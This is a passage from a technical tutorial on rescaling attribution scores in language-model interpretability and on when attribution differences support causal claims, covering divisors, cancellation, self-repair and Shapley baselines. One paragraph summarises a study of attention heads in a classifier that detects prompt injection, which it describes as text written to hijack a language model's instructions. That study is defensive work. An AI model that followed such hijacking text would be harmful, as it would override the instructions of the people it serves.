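An attribution difference of 0.4 is hard to judge on its own. It might be the largest in its layer, a tenth of the change in the output, or less than a harmless rewording of the input would cause. To make such comparisons, analysts use *score rescaling*, which divides the scores, once computed, by a reference number. The analyst chooses this number, unlike the divisor in a normalisation layer, and the choice can change which component ranks first.

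### Common divisors

Here $\Delta s_c$ is the attribution difference of component $c$, $\Delta y$ is the change in the output between the two inputs, and $k$ runs over components.

| Divisor | Rescaled score | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over the layer | $\Delta s_c \,/ \sum_{k \in \text{layer}(c)} \lvert\Delta s_k\rvert$ | How much of its layer's response comes from this component? |
| Sum over the network | $\Delta s_c \,/ \sum_{k} \lvert\Delta s_k\rvert$ | How much of the whole network's response comes from it? |
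| Change in output | $\Delta s_c \,/\, \Delta y$ | What fraction of the change in the answer does it account for? |
| Largest score | $\Delta s_c \,/ \max_k \lvert\Delta s_k\rvert$ | How does it compare with the strongest component? |
| Spread under control edits | $\Delta s_c \,/\, \tau_c$ | Is the response larger than rewording would cause? |
| Activation size | Influence on a target / the target's typical activation | How large is the influence by the target's own standards? |
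| Frequency of use | Total score / number of uses | How strong is the component each time the model uses it? |

The sum over the network, the change in output and the largest score are each the same for all components, so dividing by any of them leaves the ranking by size unchanged for a single matched pair. The other divisors vary between components or layers and can change the ranking.

Dividing each component's score by the change in output gives shares that add up to 1 if the scores satisfy completeness. In Gao and Gao's sentence-labelling experiment, the shares were 84% for attention in layers 30–35, 27% for attention in layers 21–29, −19% for the late MLPs and 8% for everything else.

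Li and colleagues use the same divisor for the effects of interventions. If $\Delta y^{\text{abl}}$ is the change in output that remains after ablating a set of heads, and $\Gamma$ is how far patching those heads moves the output towards its value on the other input, their two scores are

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta y^{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta y|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta y - \Gamma|}{|\Delta y|} .$$

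With $\Delta y = 2$, a patch that moves the output by 1.4 scores 0.7, and so does one that overshoots by moving it 2.6. A patch that moves it by 5 scores −0.5, because it leaves the output further from its target than no patch would. Li and colleagues report negative scores instead of setting them to zero, which would hide such cases.

These ratios are meaningless if the output did not change, and a small change magnifies any error in the scores. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), which studies how a language model uses what it infers about a conversation partner's expertise, divides each patching effect by the gap between the two unpatched runs and excludes cases where that gap is below 0.05 in probability. This threshold removed 20.1% of the cases.

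With several pairs, dividing the average contribution by the average change is safer than averaging the ratios. Suppose a head accounts for 2 out of a change of 4 on one pair, and for 0.09 out of 0.1 on another. The average of the two ratios is 0.70, because the tiny second change counts as much as the first. The head's average contribution divided by the average change is 0.51.

Dividing scores by the largest one lets a single extreme value shrink all the others. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) therefore divides by the Euclidean norm of the scores instead. But this norm grows with the number of scores. If every token scores 1, the rescaled score is 0.1 for a 100-token prompt and 0.05 for a 400-token prompt. Dividing by the root mean square, as *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) does for image heatmaps, gives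 1 in both cases.

### Scaling by control edits

To compare a response to the factor with a response to rewording, measure each component's attribution difference on $M$ control edits $x''_m$ of original inputs $x_m$ and take the root mean square:

$$\tau_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[s_c(x_m) - s_c(x''_m)\big]^2} .$$

The root mean square includes the average change in score, which the standard deviation subtracts. If every rewording raised a head's score by exactly 0.5, the root mean square would be 0.5, but the standard deviation would be zero even though the head responds to rewording.

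Subtracting an average is a problem for signed scores in general because it can change their signs. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) converts token scores into z-scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This works for the paper's purpose of finding tokens that receive unusually strong attention. But the same method would turn attribution scores of 5, 4 and 3 into about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, giving the third token a negative score even though it supports the answer.

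A component that hardly ever changes can also get a high ratio from a negligible response. With $\Delta s_c = 0.001$ and $\tau_c = 0.0001$, the ratio is 10. Setting a minimum value for $\tau_c$ before looking at the results prevents this.

### Scaling by activation size and frequency of use

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a small language model into thousands of simple pieces and measured how strongly each piece influences later ones. Their basic score for one piece's influence on another is a gradient times an activation, multiplied by the first piece's *causal importance* $g$. This is a trained estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much the model needs the piece at a given token. They add up these scores over a dataset to get a total $A$, then rescale it:

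$$\hat{A}(c_1 \to c_2) = \frac{A(c_1 \to c_2)}{\big(\sum_{t} g_{c_1,t}\big)\cdot \mathrm{RMS}(a_{c_2})} .$$

The sum over tokens $t$ is roughly the number of times the model uses piece $c_1$, so dividing by it gives the influence per use. Suppose one piece has a total influence of 500 over 1,000 uses and another has 20 over 10 uses, with targets of equal size. The first piece matters more over the whole dataset, but the second has four times as much influence per use (2.0 compared with 0.5). The second average is less reliable, however, because it comes from only 10 uses.

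The other divisor is the root mean square of the target's activation $a_{c_2}$, whose scale is partly arbitrary. Each piece consists of a vector that reads from the network and a vector that writes to it. Doubling the reading vector and halving the writing vector leaves the model's output unchanged but doubles the activation, and therefore every influence on that piece. Dividing by the root mean square cancels this factor of two.

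Bushnaq and colleagues apply this rescaling only to totals over a dataset and use the unscaled scores on single prompts. To rescale a matched pair this way, an analyst should compute both divisors once, on a common set of texts, so that the same divisors apply to the original and counterfactual inputs.

### Rescaling before subtracting

Suppose two components score $(6, 2)$ on the original input and $(3, 1)$ on the counterfactual. The attribution differences are $(3, 1)$. If the analyst first divides each input's scores by their sum, both inputs give $(0.75, 0.25)$, so both differences are zero even though the total fell from 8 to 4.

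To see what went missing, let $S$ be the sum of the scores on an input and $p_c = s_c/S$ the share of component $c$. The identity used earlier for activations and sensitivities gives

$$\Delta s_c = \operatorname{mean}(S)\,\Delta p_c + \operatorname{mean}(p_c)\,\Delta S .$$

Rescaling first keeps only $\Delta p_c$, the change in the share. In the example, the shares did not change, so the first component's entire difference of 3 comes from the other term, $0.75 \times 4$. Rescaling first can also reverse a sign, as dividing two answers' scores by their norms did in an earlier example.

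A change in share is the right quantity for some questions, such as whether a model's relative reliance on two heads changes after an edit, but not for finding what changed the output.

Software can rescale the scores for each input without the analyst noticing. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) points out that most LRP rules roughly preserve the total relevance but do not fix how much relevance the output starts with. If an analyst starts the backward pass from 1 instead of from the logit difference, the scores add up to about 1 on every input, so subtracting one input's scores from another's compares shares of the total.

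Heatmaps often have the same problem, because plotting tools give each map's maximum the darkest colour. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends dividing a whole set of maps by the 99th percentile of their values, because outliers affect it less than they affect the maximum. With *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a method for showing where an image classifier detects a concept, maps for images that lacked one concept had an average value of 0.44 when each map was stretched to run from 0 to 1, but an average as low as 0.0001 when the limits came from a fixed set of reference images.

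### Sums over a layer or over the network

Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, give both kinds of sum for attention heads. They multiply each head's output by a gate set to 1 and measure the slope of the model's loss with respect to the gate. The absolute value of that slope is the importance $I^{(l,h)}$ of head $h$ in layer $l$. The two rescaled versions are

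$$\tilde{I}^{(l,h)}_{\text{layer}} = \frac{I^{(l,h)}}{\sum_{h'} I^{(l,h')}}, \qquad \tilde{I}^{(l,h)}_{\text{global}} = \frac{I^{(l,h)}}{\sum_{l'}\sum_{h'} I^{(l',h')}} .$$

They describe the layer-wise version as robust to differences in scale between layers, but it also removes real differences between them. For example, heads A and B in one layer might have attribution differences of 3 and 1, while heads C and D in another have 0.4 and 0. The last column divides each head's difference by its spread under control edits, assumed here to be 1.5 for A and 0.1 for the others.

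| Head | Difference | Share of layer | Share of network | Relative to control edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.75 | **0.68** | 2 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | **10** |
| C | 0.4 | **1.00** | 0.09 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Head C ranks first in the layer-wise ranking only because nothing else in its layer responded. It ranks third when scores are rescaled by the global sum. The last column ranks B first because A reacts strongly to any rewording. All three rankings are correct but measure different things, and only the global one orders the heads by how much they contributed to the change.

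Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) combine the two levels in a study of a classifier that detects prompt injection, text written to hijack a language model's instructions. They multiply a head's projection onto the answer direction by its share of its layer's output and by the layer's share of the network's total:

$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\; C_{k,h}\; \alpha_k, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1 .$$

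Here $\Delta_{k,h}$ is the projection of head $h$ in layer $k$. A head that dominates a minor layer no longer ranks first, because $\alpha_k$ is small. But a longer output vector raises both the projection and, usually, the head's share of its layer, so the product counts size more than once. The scores also no longer add up to the logit.

In their ablation test, the weighting had no consistent advantage. They removed the six top heads and measured the fall in F1, which combines the rates of missed attacks and false alarms. For heads chosen on correctly detected attacks, F1 fell by 0.014 with the combined score and 0.009 with the projection alone. For heads chosen on harmless prompts, it fell by 0.009 with the combined score and 0.015 with the projection alone. On the harmless prompts themselves, the heads chosen by the combined score mattered slightly more, since removing them caused 9 additional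 errors, while removing those chosen by the projection alone corrected 47. All these effects are small for a test set of 30,000 prompts.

### Scores that cancel

Suppose two components have attribution differences of 5 and −4.9. Dividing each by their sum, 0.1, gives "shares" of 50 and −49. If the second difference were −5.1, the sum would be −0.1 and the shares would be −50 and 51, so a small change in one score reverses both signs. Dividing the original differences by the sum of their absolute values, 9.9, gives 0.51 and −0.49, which barely change if the second difference becomes −5.1.

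Cancellation on this scale is normal in language models. Oskin (2026, *Through the Looking Glass*) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small and scored each of its 46,080 neurons and attention channels by its direct contribution to the predicted token's logit. Contributions against the token typically added up to twenty times the size of the net contribution. Oskin then ranked the components and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the total, using three definitions of "total".

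| Total | Components needed (median of 115 predictions) |
|---|---|
| Signed scores | 53 |
| Positive scores only | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 23,971 |

In twelve publicly available models, the same comparison gave 31 to 330 components using signed scores and 3,291 to 210,394 using absolute values.

Oskin argues for the signed total because it is what reaches the logit. Ablation supports the claim that a small group of components matters, since removing the top 13 was typically enough to change the prediction, while removing 13 random ones was not. But "53 components carry 90% of the prediction" is easy to misread, because the 90% is a share of the signed total. If the opposing contributions are twenty times that total, the supporting ones are about twenty-one times it, and the 53 components supply only about 4% of the support. The rest is still present, but opposing contributions cancel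 most of it. Anyone reporting a count of important components therefore needs to say which total it refers to.

Scores can keep their signs even when the divisor uses absolute values. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods for image classifiers, takes absolute values and then rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. This would turn scores of −4, 0 and 2 into 1, 0 and 0.5, so the strongest evidence against a class would look like the strongest evidence for it. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) sets negative scores to zero and makes the rest sum to 1, which turns the same scores into 0, 0 and 1. The scores had to form a probability distribution because the study used them to predict where people look, and this version worked best.

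The sign of a score also affects which components an analyst selects. Oskin removed the top 16 components and divided the fall in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all other logits. The ratio was 5.1 with components ranked by signed score and 2.9 with components ranked by absolute value. An absolute ranking includes components that oppose the token, and removing those can raise its logit.

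### Heads, channels and neurons

Rankings that mix attention and MLPs also depend on what counts as one component. In GPT-2 Small, an attention head produces 64 numbers, called channels, and each channel multiplies its own fixed output vector, as a neuron does. A head's score is the sum of its channels' scores. If each channel scores 0.05, the head scores 3.2 and outranks a neuron that scores 1, even though the neuron outranks every channel.

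Oskin measured the effect of this choice. When each attention channel was counted separately, reaching 90% of the signed total took 53 components, made up of about 14 channels (27%) and 39 neurons. When whole heads were counted instead, it took 24 components, made up of about 11 heads (45%) and 13 neurons. Attention's share rose mainly because heads are larger units, so fewer neurons were needed to reach 90%.

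*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) ranks whole heads and single neurons in one list. Most of the top entries are heads, and the share of neurons grows as more of the list is included. The paper interprets this as a division of labour, but one would expect the same pattern simply because each head is a bundle of channels and is being compared with individual neurons.

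The sum of attention's signed scores is the same whether one adds channels or heads, but the sum of absolute values depends on the unit. Two channels that score 3 and −2 have an absolute total of 5, but a head made of those two channels scores 1. Regrouping can therefore change a layer-wise or global divisor as well as the ranking. To compare attention with MLPs, an analyst should compare either channels with neurons or the signed totals of whole layers.

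### Rescaling and causal effects

Rescaling cannot turn a score into a causal effect. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change their correlation with any other measurement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with actual activation patching across the layers of two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in one model and 0.089 in the other, and rescaling the scores this way would not improve the second figure.

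Using a separate divisor for each layer could change the ranking of components, but only an intervention can show whether the new ranking is better. In Oskin's model, direct scores gave the later half of the network about twice as much credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the top 16 components changed 32% of predictions when they came from the later half and 29% when they came from the earlier half. Halving the later scores would make the two halves about equal, but the ablation is the only reason to choose a divisor of two. Removing the components lowered the logit by only 42% to 50% of their total score, so the scores did not predict the size of the effect either.

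Nadaf found a larger mismatch in a reward model. On one pair of answers, the last layer's MLP had the highest attribution, at 5.60 units of reward, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first layer's MLP changed the reward by 30.31, although its attribution was unremarkable.

### Reporting rescaled scores

1. Subtract before rescaling, unless the question is about shares. If the scores must be rescaled first, use one divisor for both inputs, since $s_c(x)/D - s_c(x')/D = \Delta s_c/D$.
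2. Keep the signs of the scores, and take absolute values only in the divisor or when ranking the finished differences by size.
3. State the divisor, the unit counted as a component and any minimum below which results were left out.
4. Publish the raw scores for both inputs. Shares of 0.75 and 0.25 could come from scores of 6 and 2 or of 3 and 1, and a reader who has only the shares can't tell which.
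5. Repeat the ranking with another divisor that suits the question. If a different component comes first, as in the example with heads A, B and C, report both rankings and what each one measures.

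## When an attribution difference is causal evidence

An attribution score can predict a causal effect under some conditions, although rescaling can't turn the score into one. The conditions depend on whether the analyst wants to claim that the edit changed the output, that the factor caused the change, or that a particular component mediated it.

A causal claim about the edit doesn't require attribution. The analyst runs the same network on both inputs, and $F(x) - F(x')$ is the effect of the edit on that network's output for that text. Nothing else can differ between the runs, such as the output measure or random choices during sampling. To extend the claim to other texts, the analyst needs independent pairs of original and edited inputs.

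Every edit changes more than the factor of interest, so attributing a change in output to that factor requires control edits. Editing the factor must change the output more than a rewording of similar size that keeps the factor fixed, and the effect must persist across different wordings of the factor.

Only the claim about components depends on attribution scores. It requires evidence that a component's score matches the effect that changing the component has on the output.

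### How far a score can be from an effect

Li and colleagues state the required match as a theorem. Let $H$ be a set of attention heads and $F(H) = \sum_{c \in H} \Delta s_c$ the sum of their attribution differences. Ablating the heads changes the output on input $x$ to

$$y^{\text{abl}}(x) = y(x) - \sum_{c\in H} s_c(x) + \xi(x) ,$$

where $\xi(x)$ is whatever the scores get wrong. Subtracting the same equation for the counterfactual input gives

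$$\Delta y - \Delta y^{\text{abl}} = F(H) - \Delta\xi .$$

The left side is the part of the output change that disappears when the heads are ablated. If $\Delta\xi$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the summed attribution differences predict this effect to within $\varepsilon$. A similar argument gives the same bound for the patching effect $\Gamma$ if the average error after patching is also at most $\varepsilon$. The condition for ablation is slightly weaker, because an error that is equal on both inputs cancels.

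Analysts usually report such effects as fractions of $\Delta y$. The removal and recovery scores introduced earlier both have the form $1 - |\Delta y - u|/|\Delta y|$, where $u$ is the measured effect. Replacing $u$ with the prediction $F(H)$ changes the score by at most $\varepsilon/|\Delta y|$. Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for the two extreme cases in the symbol-counting experiment:

| Order of the symbols | Change in output | Largest error in the normalised score |
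|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.239 | $0.1/0.239 \approx 0.42$ |
| Random | 3.184 | $0.1/3.184 \approx 0.03$ |

With the symbols in random order, a predicted removal score of 0.90 would mean a true score between 0.87 and 0.93. With the Bs first, the true score could be anything from 0.48 to the maximum of 1. A small $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee a high score. If the heads' attribution differences add up to half of $\Delta y$, the theorem predicts that they account for about half of the effect.

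The theorem does not guarantee that $\varepsilon$ is small. The equation for $y^{\text{abl}}$ would hold even if the scores were random numbers, because $\xi$ would absorb the error. The analyst therefore has to measure $\varepsilon$. A high correlation between scores and effects does not show that it is small. If every ablation effect were half the summed score, the correlation would be perfect, but the prediction for a set with a summed score of 2 would still be off by 1.

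Dividing each head's score by the final normalisation divisor removes one source of error. Li and colleagues omit the divisor and define the score as the head's raw projection onto the answer direction. If the divisor is 10 on both inputs, an increase of 2 in the projection directly raises the logit difference by only 0.2, and the other 1.8 becomes part of $\xi$.

An analyst can estimate $\varepsilon$ by intervening on a sample of head sets and recording the largest gap between predicted and measured effects. The estimate applies only to sets like those in the sample. If a paper's conclusion names just one set, it is simpler to intervene on that set and report the result.

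### A contribution that a later layer cancels

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference on the original input and 1 on the counterfactual. A later MLP layer reads the head's output and adds −3 and −1. The head's attribution difference is 2, but its total effect is 0, because ablating the head also removes the MLP's opposing contribution and leaves the logit difference unchanged.

The mismatch $\varepsilon$ is 2 for the head alone. It is 0 for the head and the MLP together, because their attribution differences sum to 0 and their joint effect is also 0. The score of 2 correctly measures the head's direct effect, but it would be a mistake to report it as the head's total effect.

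This example is entirely linear, so direct logit attribution can fail this way even without curvature or interactions. Attribution patching would give the head the correct score of 0, because its gradient includes the route through the MLP.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses the general problem that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. In an example that Mueller credits to the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the boulder is not the reason the hiker survives. Likewise, the head changes the residual stream along the answer direction, and changes along that direction normally change the answer, but the answer doesn't depend on the head.

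Even if head A affects head B, and head B affects the output, A may not affect the output. Mueller expects such chains to fail by default in neural networks, unless all the information passes through the intermediate step. The whole residual stream meets this condition, but a single head or neuron rarely does. An analyst who has shown both links should therefore still test whether A affects the output.

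Some components that fail this test are still worth keeping because they explain how an important component gets its information. An earlier study of how the small model Pythia-70M continues numbered lists had found an internal feature that promotes the next item, but not what produced it. Mueller used that feature's activation as the output to explain, instead of the logit difference. This revealed a chain of features that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. An analyst can make the same substitution with matched pairs by attributing the change in one head's activation instead of the change in the answer.

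### Two positions that carry the same information

Total effects can mislead as well. In the attention self-repair that Edin and colleagues identified, a head attends equally to two positions with the same value, so removing either one changes nothing. For example, suppose a matched pair has three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, and the factor edit changes the attention scores of the first two from 5 to −5.

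| Attention scores | Head's output |
|---|---|
| Original: 5, 5, 0 | 0.997 |
| One score changed: −5, 5, 0 | 0.993 |
| Counterfactual: −5, −5, 0 | 0.013 |

Patching one counterfactual score into the original run lowers the output by 0.003, while patching both lowers it by 0.983. An analyst who tested the scores one at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters.

Gradients also fail, because the two equal contributions cancel in the slope, which is above zero only because of the tiny weight on the third position. On the original input the slope is $0.498 \times 0.0034 \approx 0.0017$. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the change of 10 in each score and estimates a fall of 0.017 per score, or 0.033 for both, which is about 30 times too small.

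The slope with respect to the attention *weights* does not vanish, so the problem affects the queries, the keys and the earlier components that supply them, which determine the scores. It seems to be common. Edin and colleagues found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input among the most important 1% of attention weights, depending on the model and dataset. The count also depends on their thresholds for calling two contributions equal.

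Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if only one of the throws is removed, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown such simultaneous redundancy in large language models, and that the contributions of components with the same effect usually add up, so each component is detectable. The attention scores that Edin and colleagues found are close to a real case of overdetermination.

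Edin and colleagues point out that the choice between the joint and the single effect depends on the causal question. For a matched pair, if the edit changed both scores, their joint effect is part of the explanation. If it changed only one and the head's output stayed the same, the changed score did not matter to this contrast.

### Patching in both directions

Patching one original score into the *counterfactual* run raises the head's output from 0.013 to 0.993. The same component therefore has an effect of 0.003 or 0.980, depending on which run the analyst patches.

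Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace this gap to an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. Write $y_{11}$ for the output when both come from the original input and $y_{00}$ when both come from the counterfactual. With the component from the original and the rest from the counterfactual, the output is $y_{10}$, and in the reverse case it is $y_{01}$. Then

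$$\underbrace{y_{11} - y_{01}}_{\text{removed from original}} = \underbrace{y_{10} - y_{00}}_{\text{added to counterfactual}} + \underbrace{\big(y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}\big)}_{\text{interaction}} .$$

In the attention example, the interaction is about −0.977, which hides almost the entire effect of 0.980.

Its size is at most the product of the change in the component's output, the change in everything that bypasses the component, and the largest curvature of the function that the later layers compute. Both changes are small when the two inputs are close. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of GPT-2 Small by their effects in each direction and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.996 when the edit only switched a word between singular and plural. On prompts like the John and Mary example, it was 0.919 when the two names traded places and 0.509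 when a less similar prompt served as the counterfactual. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation for these less similar prompts was only 0.15. A closely matched pair therefore helps to support claims about components as well as to isolate the factor.

Each direction of intervention can miss components that matter. Heads that perform the same function look unimportant when the analyst removes only one of them from the original run. Heads that detect a repeated name look unimportant when the analyst adds only them to the counterfactual run, because they have an effect only if other heads are also active. Mueller recommends using both kinds of intervention and counting a component as a cause if either has an effect.

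Even then, the effects of patching components one at a time do not predict the effect of patching them together. In GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 attention heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as responsible for the task lowered it by about 4.7. Some of the other heads were evidently reducing the logit difference before they were patched.

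### Backups that become active after a removal

Self-repair can also involve a component that contributes little until another one fails. Suppose a primary component $p$ and a backup $b$ produce the output

$$y = p + (1 - p)\,b , \qquad p = b = 1 .$$

The output is 1 and stays 1 if either component alone is set to zero, but it falls to 0 if both are. The slopes with respect to $b$ and $p$ are $1 - p = 0$ and $1 - b = 0$, so gradients also miss both components.

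Philosophers call this case *preemption*. It is like two rocks thrown at a bottle, where the first breaks it and the second would have broken it a moment later. Mueller considers preemption easier to investigate than overdetermination, because an analyst who has found the active cause can remove it and look for whatever takes over. In overdetermination the causes act at the same time, so it isn't clear where to start.

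Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this search into a method. They prove that an inactive backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same slope and the same ablation effect. No score based on these three quantities in the intact model can then tell them apart. Their method therefore measures each component's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of primary components $S$:

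$$\mathrm{growth}(u) = E\big(\text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S\big) - E\big(\text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}\big) .$$

Here $E$ is the variance of the changes in the model's logits, weighted by the original output probabilities and averaged over text positions, so adding the same constant to every logit counts as no change. In the two-component example, removing $b$ has no effect while $p$ is present but lowers the output by 1 once $p$ is removed.

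Gong and colleagues tested the method on prompts like the John and Mary example in GPT-2 Small. Three heads, called name movers, normally copy the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight documented backup heads raise their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

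The table shows how well each score separated the eight backup heads from the other heads. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance.

| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| AtP* | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
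| Growth in ablation effect | Both, compared | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states of the model. A version of AtP* that makes the same comparison reached an AUC of 0.938, but it requires backward passes. The change in direct logit scores reached 0.971, but this is close to the measure earlier researchers used to identify the backups. Removing other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage gave an AUC of only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the model is disrupted.

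A further test supports the claim that the selected heads carry out the repair. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight highest-ranked heads at their original outputs, so that these eight could not compensate. The logit difference fell by another 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead.

The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied task. Across twelve tests covering four mechanisms, growth in the ablation effect agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12. The method also requires a primary set of components to remove. The analyst can use an attribution difference to choose this set, remove it from both runs of a matched pair, and recompute the differences. A component whose difference grows is a candidate backup for the factor.

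### What complete and linear attributions cannot tell a user

So far the failures have come from interactions between components. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit that applies even to a function of one variable. A user wants to know how the output responds to feature $j$ close to the input $x$, for example whether it rises or falls, and has only the attribution score to go on. The theorem has three premises:

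- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near $x$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of $x$ that the user is asking about.

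Under these premises, for any rule that uses the score to decide between "rises" and "falls", the worst-case success rates on models that rise and on models that fall add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin gives a total of 1.

Two models of one variable can get the same attribution score even if they behave differently near the input. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Model A computes $f(x) = x$. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls as $2 - x$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. Near the input, however, A is rising and B is falling. The score reflects the model's behaviour at the distant baseline, but the user asked about its behaviour near the input.

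Bilodeau and colleagues also found this problem in networks they trained on five tabular and three image datasets, so it is not limited to contrived models. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, as expected, since a gradient measures exactly how the output responds to a very small change. On images, every method was near chance.

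Part of this result does not apply to a matched pair, because the pair compares the original input with one particular alternative. For both models, changing the input from 1 to 0 changes the output by 1, which the analyst can find by running the model at 0. When the analyst uses the counterfactual as the baseline, the baseline is the same point the question is about, so the theorem's third premise no longer fits.

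This exception applies only to the total change in output. When an edit changes several features, completeness fixes only the sum of their scores, so finding the effect of changing one feature alone requires another run with only that feature changed. Comparing two inputs also doesn't show how the model responds to a third. In model B, for example, comparing 0 with 1 doesn't show that the output peaks at 0.9.

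Testing each alternative takes one extra run, far fewer than exploring a whole neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to test whether changing any of ten features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with at least a 90% chance of detecting such a change. Even that figure assumes the output can't change faster than the input.

### Which causal question a baseline answers

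Choosing a baseline also means choosing how to treat the other features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) examined this choice for Shapley values in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Shapley values measure a feature's contribution by dropping other features and averaging over the values they might have had. The average can use the dropped features' usual distribution or their distribution given the values of the features that remain.

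Suppose a model returns its first input, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the two inputs are always equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The average output is ½. For the input $(1, 1)$, the output is 1, so the scores must add up to the remaining ½.

| Distribution of dropped features | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Usual distribution | 0.50 | 0 |
| Given the remaining features | 0.25 | 0.25 |

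With the second choice, keeping only $x_2 = 1$ implies that $x_1$ is also 1, which raises the expected output from ½ to 1. The irrelevant feature $x_2$ gets half the attribution because it predicts $x_1$.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the usual distribution on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output however they are related in the outside world, and setting one input by hand leaves the others unchanged. The relevant quantity is therefore the interventional expectation $\mathbb{E}[y \mid \mathrm{do}(x_2 = 1)]$, which is still ½, rather than the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_2 = 1]$, which is 1.

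Suppose an analyst creates a counterfactual text by changing "he" to "she" in a sentence about a man with a beard. Keeping every other word the same tests the effect of the pronoun. If a language model rewrites the rest of the sentence to fit, it may also remove the beard. The resulting difference then reflects how the model under study treats typical texts about women compared with typical texts about men. Both comparisons are legitimate, but an analyst who uses the rewritten text may attribute the effect of the beard to the pronoun.

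Strict intervention can test a trained network on inputs that never occur in the data, where its behaviour may be arbitrary. In the two-input example, the usual distribution gives weight to such combinations, including $(1, 0)$. A good matched pair avoids this by changing only the factor in a text where both versions sound natural.

An analyst who intervenes on a component, such as an attention head, must also choose what to replace its output with. Setting the output to zero tests what would happen if the head contributed nothing, replacing it with an average tests what would happen if the head behaved as usual, and patching in its output from the counterfactual run tests what would happen if the head had responded to the other input. Patching corresponds most closely to an attribution difference, because the output it patches in is the one whose score the analyst subtracts.

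### Attribution as a cheap screen

These objections matter much less if attribution only decides which components to test. The shortlist has to include most of the important components, but $\varepsilon$ need not be small, because interventions can then rule out the unimportant ones. Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 between summed attribution differences and ablation effects across 500 random head sets for each symbol order. These correlations are too weak for attribution to replace an intervention but strong enough for making a shortlist, and computing the scores takes one run per input instead of one per component.

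Gema and colleagues, for example, identified retrieval heads using scores from a single forward pass per prompt, yet disabling the 50 top-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B stopped the model from finding the answer. Because the score measures how much a head contributes to the correct answer, this result might seem circular, so they also disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores. These heads also contributed strongly to the correct answer, but mainly from text outside the relevant passage, and disabling them did no more damage than disabling random heads.

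The ranking of individual heads was much less reliable than the set as a whole. Only two of the ten highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B were also among the top ten by activation patching, and only three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore describe the heads as collectively causal, without claiming that each one matters individually.

Scores can also identify components that single interventions miss. In the example with two equal attention positions, the contribution score is each position's weight times its value, which is about 0.5 for both. The name movers in GPT-2 Small likewise have large direct scores, although removing them barely changes the answer. The errors of attribution and ablation therefore partly differ, which is a reason to use both.

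The serious error in any screen is missing a component that matters. The clearest examples are backup components that are inactive in the intact model, because neither attribution scores nor single ablations in that model can find them. The remedy is to screen again after removing the components found so far, and also to patch random groups of low-ranked components.

### Checklist

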